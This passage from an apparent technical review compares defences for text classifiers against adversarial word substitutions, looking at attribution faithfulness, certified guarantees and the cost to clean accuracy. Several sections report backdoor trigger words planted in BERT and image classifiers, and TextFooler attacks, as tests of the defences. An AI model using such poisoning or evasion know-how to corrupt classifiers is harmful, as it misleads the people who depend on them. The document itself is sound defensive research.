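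The test result also depends on which label the attribution explains. Manna and Sett explain the predicted label, so in this example the second attribution is for "negative" and every sign flips. The score for "wonderful" goes from 1.0 to −1.0, although its role in the classifier is the same. The distance between the two attributions, measured from 0 to 1 by how the three tokens are ranked, is 0.67. It would be only 0.33 if both attributions explained "positive".

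The two demands are compatible because one applies when the label stays the same and the other when it changes. However, both use the label to judge whether the classifier's reasoning has changed, and either can change without the other.

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | The attribution should stay nearly the same | The attribution should change |
| **New label** | Only the edited words' scores need to change | The attribution should change |

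The top-right case arises when a classifier has backup evidence. Suppose it relies on "wonderful" when that word is present and on "!" otherwise. Replacing "wonderful" with a synonym it doesn't recognise leaves the label positive, but a faithful attribution must then highlight "!". A stability test would count this change against the attribution. Manna and Sett cite an experiment by Ju and colleagues (2021), which found that attributions may shift because the model's reasoning has changed.

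A gradient gives the classifier's exact slope at one point, so if it changes sharply after a small edit, the slope has changed sharply too. Robust training can remove that instability by changing the classifier, while averaging or smoothing the explanation afterwards would only hide it.

Planted evidence could help separate the cases. If researchers know that a classifier relies on one inserted token, they can edit other words and check whether the attribution still ranks the token first. They can then remove the token and check whether the attribution changes.

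### A guarantee for classifiers that vote

For classifiers that use randomized smoothing, there is a provable guarantee against attackers who try to hide their edits. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, explain classifiers such as RanMASK, which take a vote over many copies of a text with random words hidden. For a text of $n$ words, the score of word $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{n} \Pr(\text{a copy votes for the winning label} \mid \text{word } i \text{ is visible})$$

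The classifier has already collected these votes, so the explanation takes almost no extra computation. Suppose each copy of "This is a wonderful film!" shows three of the six tokens, and the classifier votes "positive" whenever "!" is visible and half the time when it is hidden. The score for "!" is then 1/6, or 0.167, and every other token gets 0.117. The scores add up to 0.75, the share of votes for "positive". The ranking is right, but the irrelevant tokens get fairly high scores because "!" is often visible alongside them. Wang and Jia define Shapley values, the quantities SHAP estimates, for these classifiers and prove that they always rank the tokens in the same order as these scores.

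The guarantee concerns an attacker who changes the predicted label and wants the edited words to keep low scores. The attacker can affect only the copies that show at least one edited word. Enough of those copies must switch to the new label for it to win the vote, which tends to raise the edited words' scores for that label. Wang and Jia use the original votes to calculate how many edited words must appear among the top-ranked ones. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence but weakens as the attacker edits more words. It doesn't cover attacks that change the explanation without changing the label.

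Wang and Jia also tested *EnsembleSHAP* on SST-2, IMDB and AG News with a BERT classifier that hid 80% of the words. In one test, attackers had planted trigger words that made the classifier give the wrong label. On IMDB, the five words *EnsembleSHAP* ranked highest included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. After a TextFooler attack on IMDB, deleting the top 10% of words in *EnsembleSHAP*'s ranking changed the label of 98% of reviews, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values. The comparison favours *EnsembleSHAP*, though, because Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier rather than for the vote, which would have taken far more computation.

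## What do these methods cost in accuracy on clean data?

Most robustness training changes a text classifier's accuracy on unaltered text by less than two points, and sometimes raises it. Methods that guarantee robustness can reduce accuracy much more, by up to 6.6 points on film reviews.

The table gives the main results in percent. The A2T, RanMASK and CERT-ED rows show accuracy, and the REGEX rows show macro F1, which weights every class equally. The medical-coding rows show micro F1, which weights every code assignment equally. The GLUE score averages several measures over eight tasks.

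| Year | Method | Model | Data | Ordinary | Defended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A2T | BERT | IMDB | 93.97 | 94.49 | +0.52 |
| 2021 | A2T | BERT | SNLI | 90.29 | 90.16 | −0.13 |
| 2021 | A2T with words proposed by BERT | BERT | SNLI | 90.29 | 87.87 | −2.42 |
| 2023 | REGEX | BERT | SST | 90.1 | 89.7 | −0.4 |
| 2023 | REGEX | BERT | IMDB | 91.1 | 91.3 | +0.2 |
| 2023 | REGEX | BERT | Yelp | 96.9 | 96.1 | −0.8 |
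| 2023 | REGEX | BERT | Digital music | 70.6 | 72.4 | +1.8 |
| 2023 | REGEX | BERT | Pantry goods | 70.2 | 71.3 | +1.1 |
| 2023 | REGEX | BERT | Musical instruments | 71.5 | 72.9 | +1.4 |
| 2024 | Gradient penalty | RoBERTa | Medical codes | 67.7 | 68.0 | +0.3 |
| 2024 | PGD | RoBERTa | Medical codes | 67.7 | 68.1 | +0.4 |
| 2024 | RanMASK | RoBERTa | IMDB | 93.47 | 86.87 | −6.60 |
| 2024 | CERT-ED | RoBERTa | IMDB | 93.47 | 88.26 | −5.21 |
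| 2024 | CERT-ED | RoBERTa | AG News | 94.84 | 93.33 | −1.51 |
| 2025 | JacHess | BERT | GLUE | 75.2 | 78.3 | +3.1 |
| 2025 | JacHess | Llama 2 (7B) | GLUE | 86.8 | 89.5 | +2.7 |
| 2025 | Logit Jacobian penalty | Llama 2 (7B) | GLUE | 86.8 | 85.2 | −1.6 |

Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In the medical-coding study, the standard deviation of F1 between runs was 0.3 to 0.6 points, and Edin and colleagues concluded that robustness training had not affected the predictions.

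REGEX's small gain on IMDB is doubtful for another reason. Li and colleagues report an F1 of 91.1 for the ordinary classifier, but in their attack test an ordinary classifier labelled 96.0% of 400 IMDB reviews correctly before the attack. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two baselines are probably different classifiers. REGEX scored 93.0% on the 400 reviews, which suggests that it lowers accuracy by about three points.

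Results on unfamiliar data are also mixed. When Li and colleagues tested REGEX classifiers on datasets not used in training, F1 fell in nine of twelve cases, and the average change over all twelve was a drop of 0.6 points. A2T raised accuracy in six of eight cases, but it lowered the Yelp accuracy of BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes from 90.60% to 88.45%. JacHess did better than ordinary training in all six transfers that Jukić and Šnajder tried with Llama 2.

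### Why a mild penalty can raise accuracy

A large model can memorise coincidences in a small training set. Suppose only one training review mentions "Tuesday", and it is negative. The classifier can lower its loss on that review by treating "Tuesday" as a bad sign, which will cause errors on new reviews. A penalty on sensitivity makes this less likely, an effect statisticians call regularisation. Sensitivity to "Tuesday" increases the penalty and helps with only one review, while sensitivity to a word like "wonderful" helps with hundreds, enough to outweigh the penalty.

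It should help most when there is little data. *SMART*'s smoothing term fits this pattern, gaining 7.7 points on the small RTE dataset, and so do Yoo and Qi's RoBERTa results. A2T changed accuracy by +0.51 points with 8,500 training texts (Rotten Tomatoes), +0.31 with 20,000 (IMDB), +0.19 with 30,000 (Yelp) and −0.40 with 550,000 (SNLI). These tasks differ in more than size, though, and REGEX does not fit the pattern, since it lost accuracy on both its smallest dataset, SST, and its largest, Yelp.

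The JacHess gains come from a setting that favours regularisation, because Jukić and Šnajder limited every training set to 10,000 examples. Their best version also used 1,000 extra unlabelled texts. Smoothing the models on the training texts alone raised BERT's GLUE average by 1.3 points instead of 3.1, and Llama 2's by 0.8 instead of 2.7. Using the extra texts for further language-model training raised the averages by only 1.4 and 0.7 points, so the added data doesn't fully explain the gains.

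### Why a strong penalty lowers it

Some classifications depend on a single word. "I would always recommend this film" and "I would never recommend this film" need opposite labels, although only one embedding differs. Suppose the embeddings of "always" and "never" are a distance of 1 apart. To give each sentence's correct label a probability of 0.95, the classifier's score has to move from +3 to −3 over that distance, which takes a slope of at least 6. If a penalty limits the slope to 2, the best scores possible for both sentences are +1 and −1, which give each correct label a probability of only 0.73. The rest of the sentence can then easily change the label to the wrong one. Moving the two embeddings further apart could avoid this, if training allows it.

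JacHess performs worse when it smooths too much. When Jukić and Šnajder applied its curvature penalty to 50 sampled dimensions per layer instead of 10, BERT's average fell from 78.3 to 75.4, which removed nearly all the gain. Where they applied the penalty mattered even more. Penalising the steepest layers hardest gave BERT an average of 73.3 and Llama 2 an average of 81.9, both below ordinary fine-tuning, so the steep layers evidently do something useful.

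Kernel regression predicts a label from an input's similarity to the training examples. In the theorem about its loss of capacity under a gradient penalty, Granziol measures capacity by the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns in the labels that the model can follow:

$$df(\kappa) = \mathrm{tr}\left[K (K + \lambda I + \kappa G)^{-1}\right]$$

Here $K$ holds the similarities between training examples, $G$ measures how steep the predictions are at those examples, $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the gradient penalty. The degrees of freedom fall as $\kappa$ grows.

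In the simplest case, each pattern adds $\sigma/(\sigma + \lambda + \kappa g)$ to the total, where $\sigma$ is the pattern's strength in $K$ and $g$ is its steepness. For example, three patterns might have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 and steepnesses of 0.1, 1 and 10, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Without a gradient penalty, they add 0.99, 0.91 and 0.50, or 2.40 in all. With $\kappa = 0.1$, they add 0.99, 0.83 and 0.08, or 1.91. The penalty barely changes the broad pattern's contribution but removes most of the fine one's. In text, a fine pattern might be the rule that "never" reverses a recommendation.

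The theorem may carry over only partly to BERT. The matrix $G$ measures the slope of the model's output, whereas double backpropagation and REGEX penalise the slope of the loss. On examples the model fits well, the slope of the loss can be close to zero even when the output is steep, so penalising it needn't worsen the fit. The theorem is a better guide to penalties on the outputs themselves, such as JacHess and the logit Jacobian. It also assumes fixed similarities between examples, while fine-tuning changes them. Finally, it concerns fit to the training data, whereas JacHess raised accuracy on new text, so losing some capacity to fit the training data can be worthwhile.

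### Substitutions that change the true label

Training on word substitutions can also reduce accuracy by teaching the classifier wrong labels. The risk is greatest in the version of A2T where BERT proposes the replacement words, because BERT chooses words that fit the context. "Bad" fits almost anywhere that "good" does, so this version can turn a positive review into a negative one and still train on it as positive.

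This version lowered BERT's accuracy on all four datasets: by 2.42 points on SNLI, 1.60 on Rotten Tomatoes, 0.92 on IMDB and 0.49 on Yelp. The losses are larger on the datasets with short texts, where changing one word is more likely to change the label. SNLI is especially vulnerable because its labels depend on whether one sentence follows from another. Changing "A man is sleeping" to "A man is eating", for example, may change its relation to the other sentence.

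Yoo and Qi suggest that such false adversarial examples also distort measurements of robustness. When an attack changes a text's meaning, a classifier that correctly changes its answer counts as fooled, and one that misses the change counts as robust. Some of this version's gain in robustness against its own attack may therefore be insensitivity to changes in meaning.

### Why guarantees usually cost more

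A classifier trained with a gradient penalty or with adversarial examples still receives the whole text at test time. RanMASK and CERT-ED instead classify many damaged copies of the text, even when it is clean. Wang and colleagues object that masking words, as RanMASK does, disrupts grammar and meaning.

Suppose a review contains "not" once and "recommended" once, and CERT-ED makes copies of it, deleting each word with a probability of 90%. Of the copies that keep "recommended", only one in ten also keeps "not", and the rest look like praise. Training on these copies can teach the classifier to rely less on "recommended", but it can't restore the missing "not".

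A stronger guarantee requires corrupting more of the input text. Raising CERT-ED's deletion rate from 80% to 95% increases the largest number of edits it can certify from three to 13, but leaves about 12 words of an average IMDB review instead of 46.

Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED and RanMASK lose 0.2 to 5.2 points of clean accuracy, but in their own results RanMASK lost 6.6 points on IMDB. They suggest that accuracy drops most on sentiment classification because sentiment can depend on one word such as "not", whereas detecting fake news relies on features spread over the whole text. CERT-ED lost only 0.21 points on spam emails and 0.88 on LUN, a dataset of unreliable news.

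### Do image classifiers pay more?

Image classifiers can lose more accuracy. Granziol trained image networks on data in which an attacker had planted a trigger. Raising the penalty tenfold cut the trigger's success rate from 82.1% to 6.6%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training five times as long brought accuracy back to 79.1% but also raised the trigger's success rate to 70.7%. However, an input-gradient penalty raised accuracy in the Imagenette experiment by Mehrpanah and colleagues.

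Text defences may cost little because they protect little. The medical-coding study fits this explanation, as it used a tiny penalty and nobody attacked the classifiers. But the explanation fails for some other results. In attack tests on 1,000 texts per dataset, Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED, at a deletion rate of 90%, with an undefended RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in accuracy under TextFooler (points) |
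|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −6.9 | +46.0 |
| AG News | −2.5 | +34.0 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | −2.3 | +32.8 |
| Spam emails | −0.4 | +59.3 |
| LUN | −0.2 | +29.3 |

Protection improved most on spam, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. The time limit on attacks probably inflates the gains in protection, but it doesn't affect clean accuracy.

A better explanation is that the loss of clean accuracy depends on whether the defence makes the classifier discard useful evidence. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, robust training has to discard thousands of weak but informative features because the attacker can reverse them all. Replacing "great" with "terrific" keeps the evidence intact, so a classifier can ignore the difference and still classify the review correctly. This would explain why A2T made its own attack much less successful on IMDB without reducing clean accuracy. It also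 fits the accuracy losses from defences that use replacement words proposed by BERT or delete most of a film review, since both can remove or reverse the evidence for the label.

Pre-training may matter too. BERT already has useful features when fine-tuning begins, whereas Granziol trained the image networks from scratch. None of these experiments varied pre-training alone, so they can't show how much it contributes.

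### Training time

| Method | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| REGEX | 2.1 times |
| JacHess, with one unlabelled text for every ten training texts | 1.2 times |
| JacHess, with equal numbers of each | 3.2 times |
| Gradient penalty or PGD, medical coding | 4.5 times (36 hours against 8) |
| Token masking, medical coding | 1.3 times (2.5 hours of extra fine-tuning) |

Searching for adversarial examples takes up much of A2T's running time. Each attempt on an IMDB review takes about six seconds. One pass through the training data needs 4,000 adversarial examples, so the search would take over 15 hours if 43% of attempts succeeded, as they did against ordinary BERT. The search slows down as the classifier becomes harder to fool, but several processors can share the work.

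The certified methods also require more computation after training. Huang and colleagues ran the classifier on 1,000 copies of each text to make a prediction and on 4,000 to calculate a certificate. CERT-ED was about three times as fast as RanMASK.

### How researchers choose the penalty strength

Li and colleagues chose REGEX's settings by performance on a development set (labelled text kept out of training) and kept the version of each model with the highest macro F1. This favours settings that lose little accuracy on clean data. A stronger penalty that gave more protection but lost three points on clean data would probably not have been reported.

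Edin and colleagues searched at random among eight penalty weights from 0.000001 to 1 for the medical-coding models and chose 0.00001, the second smallest. Yoo and Qi weighted the ordinary and adversarial losses equally and left tuning to future work. Huang and colleagues tried three deletion rates and highlighted the best for each dataset, which was 80% for AG News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the others.

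A penalty weight that works in one study is a poor guide to the right weight in another, because the length of the gradient depends on the scale of the embeddings and the length of the text, and some methods square the gradient's length. A developer who wants robustness would do better to set a limit on the acceptable loss of clean accuracy, train classifiers with several penalty weights, and attack each one on development texts, correcting for overconfidence as Raina and colleagues did.

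### Accuracy, robustness and faithfulness together

Ideally, a study would vary the strength of one defence and report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and faithfulness at every setting. Each experiment here does only part of this. Yoo and Qi varied the number of adversarial examples from zero to the size of the training set, and measured clean accuracy and attack success on IMDB, but not faithfulness. The classifier was most robust when the number of adversarial examples was 20% of the size of the training set, and using more made little difference.

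On SST, Li and colleagues changed which attribution REGEX copies into its attention weights. The next table shows each version's F1 and how much better DeepLift does than a random ranking on sufficiency, calculated from the published scores. "Length" and "average" are two ways of turning a token's many coordinates into one score.

| Attribution copied into the attention weights | Macro F1 | DeepLift's lead over random |
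|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, length (standard REGEX) | 89.73 ± 0.05 | 0.41 |
| DeepLift, length | 87.62 ± 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Gradient, length | 83.52 ± 1.29 | 0.33 |
| None | 85.19 ± 2.80 | 0.32 |
| DeepLift, average | 87.99 ± 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Gradient times input, length | 90.83 ± 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 91.60 ± 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gradient, average | 87.81 ± 3.64 | 0.16 |
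| Gradient times input, average | 91.21 ± 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients, length, without the robustness terms | 90.57 ± 0.52 | 0.04 |

With the robustness terms alone (the row marked "None"), REGEX had an F1 of 85.19 on SST, about five points below ordinary training, and the score varied a lot between runs. Adding the attention term raised F1 to 89.73. REGEX therefore depends on the attention term, which isn't a robustness defence, to nearly match ordinary training on SST.

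Among the nine versions with robustness terms, those with larger leads tended to have lower F1, with a correlation of about −0.5. Nine versions are too few to establish a trade-off, and standard REGEX is an exception, with the largest lead and a loss of only 0.4 points. Li and colleagues didn't attack these versions, so it is unknown whether those that lost F1 became more robust.
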